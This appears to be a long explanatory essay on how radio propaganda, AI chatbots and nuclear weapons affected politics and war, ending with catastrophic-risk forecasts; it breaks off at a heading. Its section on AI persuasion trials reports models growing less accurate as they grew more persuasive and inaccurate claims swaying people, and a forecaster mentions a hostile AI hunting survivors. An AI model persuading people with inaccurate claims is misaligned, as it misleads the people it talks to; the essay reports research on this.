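Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in districts with better reception. Between November 1932 and March 1933, it grew faster there. Adena and colleagues used signal strength to predict the percentage of households in each district with a radio subscription. Each point of predicted subscription cost the Nazis 0.217 points of the vote in 1930 and gained them 0.128 points in 1933. Multiplying by the average district's predicted subscription rate gives the total effect:

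1930: −0.217 × 18.76 = −4.1 points

1933: +0.128 × 22.83 = +2.9 points

On this estimate, without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

The estimate only partly supports the claim by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, that his party could not have taken power without radio. Hitler was already chancellor when he got access to radio, and 2.9 points is about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between the last two elections. But the Nazis and their nationalist coalition partner together won about 52% in March 1933, so losing 2.9 points could have cost them their majority, unless those voters had gone to the partner instead.

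Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to decide who could hear a station, so Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from transmitters. This weakens the design, because the transmitters stood in or near big cities. The researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large town and how each district had voted in 1924, and they ran two especially useful checks. Reception was not linked to the Nazi vote in 1928, when the programmes were apolitical. The effect of radio also changed direction between 1930 and 1933, even when they held each district's signal at its 1928 strength. A hidden difference between districts with good and bad reception could explain this only if it held the Nazis back in 1930 and helped them in 1933, and few things other than the programmes would do that.

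Adena and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates, the share of an audience that changes its behaviour because of a message. Assuming four voters for each subscription, the rate was 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign lasted only five weeks and targeted poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Putting voters off a party is also easier than winning them over to one.

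The Nazis fully controlled the stations but could not persuade everyone. Better radio reception in the later 1930s was associated with more deportations of Jews in towns with a history of anti-Semitism, some of it going back to massacres during the Black Death, and with fewer deportations in towns where anti-Semitism had historically been low. Deportations at that stage followed mostly from denunciations by other Germans.

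### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority and many moderate Hutus. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsis and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. It had a strong transmitter on a mountain and a weak one in the capital, and almost all of Rwanda is hilly.

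Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the Rwandan radio station RTLM, and compared this with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the 1994 genocide. He compared villages only within the same commune, the next larger district. The courts prosecuted 62% to 69% more people in a village with complete coverage than in one with none. Most villages had poor coverage, so he attributes only about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of the national total, to the station.

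Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29% of participation by organised militias to RTLM, but only 6.5% of participation by other civilians. Most of the militia effect came from reception in neighbouring villages, up to 10 kilometres away. He argues that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited men from nearby villages. He also found no more violence in places that could hear Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme programmes, than in places that couldn't. This suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just having a radio signal.

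The main objection is that reception may be a poor measure of how many people heard the broadcasts. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, although only about 20% of the population had reception in Yanagizawa-Drott's data. Studies of Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets, and many Rwandan fields lie on slopes, where reception is better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Villages may therefore have differed much less in listening than in mapped reception.

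This objection could lower or raise the estimate. If people listened about equally in villages with good and bad reception, something other than RTLM must explain the difference in violence. But if people in villages with bad reception listened only somewhat less, the station influenced many villages counted as unaffected, and 10% is too low. The German study has better evidence of who listened, because Adena and colleagues had records of paid subscriptions, which rose with signal strength.

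Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps to predict its number of perpetrators. Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly predicted which of two random villages had more participation 64.4% of the time, and 64.5% of the time with reception left out. This is a reason for caution about the estimated effect of radio, but not a refutation, because a village's commune accounts for 72% of the differences in coverage. A model that includes the commune therefore loses little accuracy without reception, even if the broadcasts had a modest effect.

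Other research on the genocide mostly gives radio a smaller role. Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them face to face. This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's account, in which radio influenced the recruiters. Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes instead of villages and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. The station probably caused some of the violence, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than the German estimates.

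### Relief money in the United States

Radio can also change what politicians do for the people who listen. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) found that counties with many radio listeners received more money from a large American relief programme of the Great Depression. State governors divided the funds among counties, and they had more to gain by helping voters with radios, who were more likely to know whom to thank.

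*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999), an earlier version of the study, estimates the size of the effect. The programme distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak reached about 16% of Americans. Strömberg compared roughly 3,000 counties, adjusting for income, unemployment, education and other conditions. Each extra percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62% more relief money. A county with one standard deviation more radios than average (a typical difference between counties) received 11% more. Most of this came from politicians competing for the votes of informed people, and about a tenth came from higher turnout.

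This estimate is less secure than one based on terrain because it uses radio ownership, and households choose whether to buy a radio. But the most obvious bias probably makes the link between radio and spending look weaker than it is. Radio owners lived mostly in richer counties, which needed less relief, and adjusting for income and wealth made the link stronger.

### Who controlled the microphone

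The German results are the clearest evidence that radio had no fixed political effect. The same network held the Nazis back while their opponents ran it and helped them once they had taken it over. Two American studies that also use terrain to estimate radio's effect fit this pattern. *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (Wang, 2020) reports that broadcasts by Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who attacked President Roosevelt in the 1930s, reduced Roosevelt's vote, and that stations for Black listeners increased Black voter registration in the South in the early 1960s.

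Controlling the station was not always enough to persuade listeners, because they can react against what they hear. Danning cites a study of Croatian villages in which people who could receive Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalists. A single figure for the political effect of radio would therefore average opposite effects, and could be near zero even if radio had changed many elections.

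### Trials of AI persuasion

Researchers can study persuasion by AI without relying on natural experiments, because they can decide at random who talks to a chatbot and what it argues for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such trials. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in Britain, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

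The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved the average rating by almost 12 points. Giving the AI personal information about the participant made less than one point of difference. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

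A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. The AI wrote messages more than five times as long and answered almost instantly, which let it make many more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters, who had by then practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

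The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments again for their opinions, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, which measured donations to charity, AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

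*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, December 2025) reports trials on presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. An AI arguing for one of the leading candidates changed participants' preferences more than television-style video adverts usually do. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to a real campaign.

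### Why the points do not match

The AI's 13 points and the 2.9 points that radio gave the Nazis measure different things, so they don't show that AI is more than four times as persuasive as radio.

| | German radio, March 1933 | AI chats, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of votes cast | Average agreement from 0 to 100 |
| Who counts | All voters, with or without a radio | Only people who had the chat |
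| Exposure | Five weeks of broadcasts | One chat, usually under 15 minutes |
| When measured | Election day | Straight after the chat, and again later |
| Opposing side | Mostly barred from the air | Absent from the chat |

A change in average agreement doesn't translate into a fixed number of votes. Suppose all 100 people in a group rate a policy at 30 out of 100 and raise their rating to 42 after a chat. The average has risen by 12 points, but all 100 still oppose the policy. If instead ten people move from 45 to 55 and the rest don't change their ratings, the average rises by only one point, but ten people have changed sides.

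The number of people reached matters just as much. If one voter in ten had a chat that raised their agreement by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would rise by 1.3 points, and about 0.2 points of that would remain ten months later. Participants in these trials were paid, while a campaign would have to find people willing to argue with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, and its opponents could use AI too.

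Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI that urged them to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. So no simple rule can convert a rise in agreement into votes, and an AI might bring supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind.

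### What local comparisons miss

Natural experiments and randomised trials share a limit, which is that they measure differences between groups. Whatever affects both groups equally disappears from the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radio station adds 3 points to a party's vote in every village, because newspapers repeat its stories and rival politicians change their speeches, and adds another 2 points in villages that can hear it. Comparing villages gives

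(3 + 2) − 3 = 2 points

although the station's full effect is 5 points. If the shared effect were −3, the comparison would still give 2 points, while the station would have cost the party a point in villages with reception and 3 points elsewhere.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured the effect on neighbouring villages, which captured some of what spread beyond the signal's reach. But he notes that his calculation leaves out how national leaders would have responded if RTLM had gone off the air. They might have found another way to organise the killing, or the loss of the station might have weakened them. The German figures likewise leave out any political effect that radio had on every district at once.

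Strömberg's results are hard to add up for a different reason. If a governor has a fixed sum to hand out, extra money for a county with many radios must come from counties with fewer. Adding up the gains would make it seem that radio had increased total relief spending, when it had only moved money between counties.

These limits matter more as a technology spreads. The radio studies relied on years when many places still had poor reception, and they cover only broadcasting, not uses such as radar, which affected whole countries at war. So many people already use AI that a trial's control group also lives in a society that AI has begun to change. A trial can measure the effect of one conversation, but not what happens when candidates, journalists and voters all rely on the same few models. The companies that run those models could also decide which positions the models argue for, a power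 somewhat like the one the Nazis gained when they took control of German radio stations.

Nuclear weapons do not allow even a local comparison. Hills can block a radio signal but not deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps a state from attacking. About ten states have built nuclear weapons, and they chose to, often because they already had dangerous enemies. Comparing them with other states would therefore confuse the effect of the weapons with the reasons for building them. States without the bomb are not a clean control group either, because many rely on an ally's weapons and all of them would suffer from a large nuclear war.

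Wind and rain spread fallout from nuclear tests unevenly, so chance partly decided which places received more of it. Researchers can compare those places to learn how radiation affected people's health, but not whether the weapons prevented a war. Preventing war is the effect that matters most for the comparison with radio and AI, but every country has shared any such effect since 1945, so there is no world without the bomb to compare with.

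## Nuclear weapons and the record of wars since 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years, with large armies facing each other across Germany, but they never went to war with each other. Scholars trying to explain why have no world without nuclear weapons to use as a comparison, so they have studied the weapons' effects indirectly. Some have argued about what governments would have done without the bomb, and others have looked for a change in how often wars break out.

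In a 1986 article, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 the "long peace". In a passage quoted on the website E-International Relations, he lists the limited wars, revolutions and religious violence of those decades and asks whether calling them peaceful stretches the word. If China counts as a great power in 1950, the Korean War is an exception, because Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in it for almost three years.

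### The case that the bomb kept the peace

Gaddis saw nuclear weapons as one of several reasons the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other. A world with only two great powers was fairly simple to manage, and the two depended little on trade with each other. Spy satellites let each count the other's missiles. Over time their leaders also developed unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's allies alone. Nuclear weapons also removed the optimism with which governments had started earlier wars. Many leaders in 1914 expected a short war and a good result, but nobody could expect that of a nuclear war.

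The bomb may also have made the Cold War longer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998) describes a contest that already looked decided in the early 1960s, when Western economies had recovered, the Soviet Union had split with China, and the West was well ahead in nuclear weapons. According to the essay, the conflict lasted almost three more decades because nuclear weapons stabilised it. If that is right, some of the later wars between the two sides' clients should also be counted among the bomb's effects.

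The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave nuclear weapons more of the credit. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981) starts from the idea that a state attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. In a conventional war, an attacker can hope to win quickly and with few losses. Against a nuclear opponent, it has to worry that a few warheads will survive its attack and destroy its cities, and it needs no careful calculation to see that this loss would outweigh the gains. A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter even unwise leaders, as long as they are unwilling to lose their cities. Waltz concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might be a good thing.

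The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon* compares this with the view of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that more nuclear states would be worse. His main reason is that military organisations handle the weapons, and these organisations have accidents, protect their own interests and do not always build forces that can survive an attack.

### Mueller's case that the bomb was irrelevant

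Waltz and Gaddis both assume that without nuclear weapons a third world war was a serious possibility. The political scientist John Mueller denied this in 1988. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, named four other reasons why the great powers stayed at peace:

- Memory. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and no one who had lived through it wanted another.
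- Contentment. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a world war, and both had come out of the last one dominant in their own regions.
- Soviet ideology. Communist leaders hoped to spread their system by revolution and subversion, and they avoided large wars with strong opponents.
- Fear of escalation. The governments that started the two world wars thought they could keep the fighting short, whereas after 1945 leaders generally believed that a small war could grow into an unbearable one.

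Mueller's favourite evidence is American industry. During the Second World War the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 16 million pairs of boots and half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier, while fighting two enemies itself. If the Soviet army had conquered Western Europe, the Soviet Union would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, holding new territory but unable to stop the Americans from mobilising. Stalin judged countries by their production figures, so he had good reason to see this.

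Mueller also cites the Korean War. In 1950 the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, yet Stalin at least accepted a communist attack on South Korea. The Americans fought back because they remembered how appeasement had failed in the 1930s. Mueller argues that both decisions would have been the same without the bomb, and that the American response discouraged further attacks of that kind.

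Mueller disputes the common view that the threat of nuclear war is a stronger deterrent than the threat of conventional war. He compares the two to jumping from the 50th floor and jumping from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who likes being alive will refuse both. He allows that nuclear weapons could prevent a war if someone like Hitler came to lead a great power, and he calls this extra insurance against an unlikely disaster.

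### What the bomb adds to the fear of war

The best-known reply, *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* by another political scientist, Robert Jervis, appeared in the same issue of the journal. Jervis thinks the comparison with the two floors is wrong. The Second World War destroyed the German, Italian and Japanese governments, but most people in those countries survived, and many of them and their children prospered. The winners did better still. Soviet leaders might reasonably have thought the power and prestige they gained were worth the war's terrible losses. Nobody could think a full nuclear war worthwhile, because it would destroy both sides.

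Jervis also points out that a conventional war can be short. Germany in 1940 and Israel in 1967 won within weeks. Without nuclear weapons, each side in the Cold War would have kept looking for a plan to win quickly, and over the decades one of them might have believed it had found one. A slow war is also less frightening to start, because a government can stop it when the losses grow too heavy, while a nuclear war might leave no time for that.

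Mueller's four causes explain well why Stalin did not invade Western Europe. They are less convincing about forty years of crises, when a single government's belief in a quick victory could have started a war. Jervis, however, does not show that any government came close to believing this. Both arguments depend on what Soviet and American leaders would have decided in a situation they never faced.

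### Comparing pairs of states

One way to try to estimate the effect of nuclear weapons on war is to compare pairs of states that have them with pairs that do not. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) treated each pair of states in each year as one observation and found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were more likely. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in minor disputes. This pattern is known as the stability-instability paradox, because if neither side will risk a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a small one.

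Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, tabulates the wars in Rauchhaus's data:

| | Years with a war | Years without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

A standard statistical model is fitted by choosing the effect size that best matches the data, which causes a problem when one group has no wars. The best-fitting chance of war in that group is zero, so a reduction by a factor of a million fits slightly better than one by a factor of a thousand, and a factor of a billion fits better still. No estimate is best, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) compares its results with an earlier estimate that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

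The result depended on how this empty cell was handled. Bell and Miller (2013) used a method that keeps the estimate finite, and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons. The paradox also disappeared once they accounted for how often each pair had clashed before both had the bomb. Nuclear states still had more minor conflicts with non-nuclear ones, which Bell and Miller think happens because a state that gets the bomb widens its ambitions and quarrels with new opponents.

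Some arithmetic shows how little the data can decide. The other pairs had 62 wars in 454,814 years, or about one war for every 7,300 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference and nuclear pairs were otherwise typical, the expected number of wars in their 805 years would be

805 × 62 ÷ 454,814 = 0.11

and the chance of seeing none would be about 90%. But nuclear pairs include bitter rivals. If they would have been thirty times as warlike as the average pair without the bomb, the expected number would be 3.3, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 4%. Whether the zero is impressive therefore depends on how dangerous these rivalries would have been without nuclear weapons, which is what Mueller and Jervis disagree about.

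The correction has problems too. Beiser-McGrath explains that, in the simplest case, a widely used version amounts to adding half an observation to every cell of the table. The rate of war for nuclear pairs then becomes 0.5 in 806, more than four times the rate for other pairs, although no nuclear pair in the data went to war. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey, 2016) found that the same correction often shrinks an effect more than even very sceptical assumptions would. The estimate of 2.7 million times was a computing error, but the finding of no significant effect is not good evidence that the effect is small.

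A single event can change the result. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the deaths passed 1,000, the usual threshold for counting a conflict as a war. Counting it as one war in 805 years would give nuclear pairs about nine times the rate of other pairs.

### Narrower comparisons

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, object to the comparison group. Most pairs of states, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight and would never seek nuclear weapons against each other. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict between 1954 and 2010, and several of these, such as Britain and France, are allies. Pooling all these pairs tells us little about India and Pakistan.

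Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Their method, synthetic control, takes a weighted average of other pairs of countries whose conflicts followed a similar course before nuclear weapons were introduced, and uses it to estimate what would have happened without them. The stability-instability paradox predicts more conflict than this estimate, and only one of the three rivalries had it. This is a better comparison, but three cases can't support a general rule.

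Other research points to a more limited form of deterrence. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, though crises were about as common. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, found that the evidence that nuclear states start more fights was fragile, but that other states did target them less often. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies got mixed results because they left out indirect conflicts. When they include these conflicts, they find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. Nuclear weapons may have moved some fighting to third countries, which would not make the world as a whole more peaceful.

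### How long a peace has to last

Another approach is to ask whether the years since 1945 are unusual. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset did this in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and returned to the method in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and called the deadliest quarter "large", which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. On average, a large war began every 6.2 years up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

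Most wars are small and a few are gigantic, so long runs of small wars happen by chance. The drop in large wars after 1940 may therefore not be the clear improvement it looks like. To test how often such runs occur, Clauset kept the dates of the 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the real list, and repeated this many times. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as quiet as the real one after 1940. About 11% contained a burst like the one from 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars.

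Clauset then extended the simulated histories into the future. If large wars keep starting at the slower rate seen since 1940, it will take about another hundred years before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might reduce the time needed.

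Clauset says that his test can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, so it does not justify the conclusion people sometimes draw, that the long peace is an illusion. He also measures something different from Gaddis, because he counts large wars anywhere, including Korea and Vietnam, which deterrence between the superpowers did not prevent. If nuclear weapons prevented only wars between great powers, which were already rare, his count would hardly change.

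### The wars of the 2020s

Clauset's list ends in 2003. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has killed far more soldiers than his threshold for a large war. If it was the only large war between states to begin from 2004 to 2025, there was one in those 22 years, compared with about three expected at the average rate for 1823 to 2003. At that rate, one or none would occur by chance roughly a fifth of the time, so the new data are weak evidence either way.

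NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but not soldiers to fight, and Russia did not attack the bases in Poland through which the weapons passed. In March 2022, President Joe Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. This restraint fits one of Mueller's causes of peace, the fear of escalation, but his other causes fit less well than they did in 1988. Few people now remember the Second World War, Soviet ideology is gone, and Russia is openly dissatisfied with its borders. The two sides still avoided fighting each other, which strengthens the case that nuclear weapons deter war between major powers.

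The war in Ukraine also shows that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In August 2024 the Ukrainian army seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal in the world, did not use a nuclear weapon. Jervis had noted a similar case from the 1973 war, when Syria almost drove the Israeli army off the Golan Heights even though Israel had nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, using missiles, drones and aircraft. India struck targets deep inside Pakistan, which it had avoided doing in 1999. Scholars still disagree about why it held back then. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one who accepts the Indian army chief's explanation, concern for world opinion, and another who credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The 2025 fighting shows that nuclear rivals can go much further than India did in 1999, though both governments stopped after four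 days.

### Radar and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Radio and the bomb can be compared more directly in the Second World War, because armed forces used both. Britain and Germany already had working radar in 1939. In 1940 British scientists took the cavity magnetron to the United States. This device produced strong radio waves only about ten centimetres long, which made radar small enough for aircraft. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up its Radiation Laboratory that autumn to develop the device. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, began in earnest in 1942.

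MIT's wartime research contracts, most of them for the Radiation Laboratory, came to about $117 million, and factories built about $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, most of it for factories that made uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, cost about $74 million, less than the Radiation Laboratory. Countries that built radar could use their first few sets immediately, but the bomb was useless until nearly all the money had been spent.

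Historians credit radar with helping the Royal Air Force find German bombers in 1940 and helping Allied aircraft find German submarines at night and in fog. In May 1943 Germany lost 41 submarines and withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes in the North Atlantic. The Allies were also reading German messages and had more escort ships and longer-range aircraft, so radar does not deserve all the credit. Germany had good radar too, so each side's radar partly offset the other's.

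The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on August 6, 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on August 8, and the United States dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki the next day. Japan announced its surrender on August 15. The historian Richard Frank thinks the bomb was the main cause of the surrender, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack mattered more. In 1946 an official American survey concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bombs or the Soviet attack.

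These views differ only by months on when the war would have ended without the bomb, but Frank estimates that more than 100,000 civilians a month were dying in the parts of Asia that Japan occupied. If the bomb ended the war three months early, it saved at least 300,000 of them, while the two bombings killed more than 100,000 people. If Japan would have surrendered in August anyway, the bomb saved almost nobody.

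Lee DuBridge, who directed the Radiation Laboratory, is said to have remarked that radar won the war and the atomic bomb ended it. The first claim is an exaggeration and historians dispute the second, but radar does seem to have mattered more in the war, because it influenced far more battles between 1939 and 1945. Since then their effects have been hard to separate, because nuclear states rely on radar to warn them of a missile attack.

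### From little effect to a third world war

Mueller's view is at the low end of the defensible range. He argues that the bomb changed how governments talked and spent money but had little effect on how the great powers behaved in crises or on whether they fought. The effect could even be slightly negative if the bomb prolonged the Cold War and encouraged indirect conflicts. The high end is the view that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous* states the difficulty: "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war."

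Clauset's model gives a rough idea of what the high end is worth. It assumes that the bomb changed nothing, and it puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. That is about 37% for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. If nuclear weapons removed this risk completely, and such a war would have killed 50 million people, they saved on average

0.37 × 50,000,000 = about 18 million lives

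If nuclear weapons removed only a tenth of the risk, the figure would fall to under 2 million. Someone who thinks the Cold War was much more dangerous than an average period would put it higher, and Mueller would put it close to zero. These figures cover only the past and don't subtract the risk of a future nuclear war.

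## Estimates of catastrophic risk from nuclear war and AI

Anyone who credits nuclear weapons with saving lives since 1945 also has to subtract the lives they may yet cost. Expected harm makes this possible, and it is the reasoning behind Silver's high ranking for the bomb. When a technology could lead to several outcomes, their contributions add up:

expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × loss from outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × loss from outcome 2) + …

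Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 2 billion. The smaller war adds 1 million expected deaths, and the larger one adds 2 million although it is only a tenth as likely. The total is 3 million expected deaths, even though there is a 98.9% chance that neither war happens.

This sum can include an event that has never happened if someone can estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. For nuclear war, scientists can work out part of the loss from what they know about fires, climate and crops. For AI, both estimates come from people's judgement.

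### How many people a nuclear war could kill

In the highest estimates, most victims of a nuclear war starve in a nuclear winter, after smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight. Heat from the fires may carry soot into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because there is no rain to wash it out.

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues modelled this chain for six possible wars in a 2022 paper. The Earth's surface cooled by 1 to 16 °C in the simulations, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. A war between India and Pakistan would put 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and one between the United States and Russia about 150 million tonnes.

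CBS News reports that the smallest of these wars, with about 100 weapons, would kill 27 million people directly and another 255 million through famine within two years. The largest, with 4,400 weapons, would kill 360 million directly and more than 5 billion through famine. Xia's team estimated that the worst wars between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people.

These famine figures assume that international trade stops and that the remaining food is shared so that it keeps as many people alive as possible. The first assumption raises the estimated death toll, while the second lowers it, because in a real famine some food would go to people who died anyway.

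Other scientists expect much less soot. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, contrasts Xia's figures with a study by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s university scientists have mostly warned of severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads have mostly doubted it.

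Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, since the prospect of famine at home weakens the case for striking first, but also thinks that neither side has been politically neutral and that the technical uncertainties are real. A scientist's funding is a reason to check the model carefully, but we can't work out from it how much soot a burning city produces.

The US Congress requested an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Xia's largest scenario uses more than twice as many weapons as the committee's largest.

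The committee found uncertainty at every step from explosion to famine, and this uncertainty accumulates. How modern cities burn and how people and markets would respond are especially uncertain. According to Ross, studies largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether the soot would get that high. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

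The death toll depends heavily on whether the war causes severe cooling. Without it, the largest war in Xia's study would kill 360 million people directly, about 4.5% of humanity. Fallout, disease and the collapse of trade would kill more, but nobody has a reliable figure for those deaths.

### The 2022 tournament

Probabilities for such a war mostly come from forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

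The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
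| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists in the last column were thirteen nuclear experts for the nuclear figures and AI experts for the AI figures, so the column partly compares two professions' views of their own subjects. The superforecasters answered on both technologies, and they thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. A small group of experts on extinction risks in general also answered on both, and their median estimates for extinction were 0.7% for nuclear weapons and 4.75% for AI.

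Scott Alexander gives a likely reason for this reversal in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Some people in bunkers or on remote islands would almost certainly survive a nuclear war, and probably the nuclear winter after it, whereas a hostile AI could hunt down survivors.

Specialists and superforecasters were closer on nuclear catastrophe than on nuclear extinction, where the specialists' estimate was more than seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

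Forecasters also struggled to turn the past into a probability. By the tournament's definition, there had been no nuclear catastrophe in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. If an event has not occurred in n years, the highest yearly risk that still fits the record at the usual 95% level is about 3 ÷ n, which here gives

3 ÷ 77 = 3.9% a year

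A risk that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, but a risk of zero is also consistent with the record. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, or added up near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each was to end in war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

### How accurate the tournament has been

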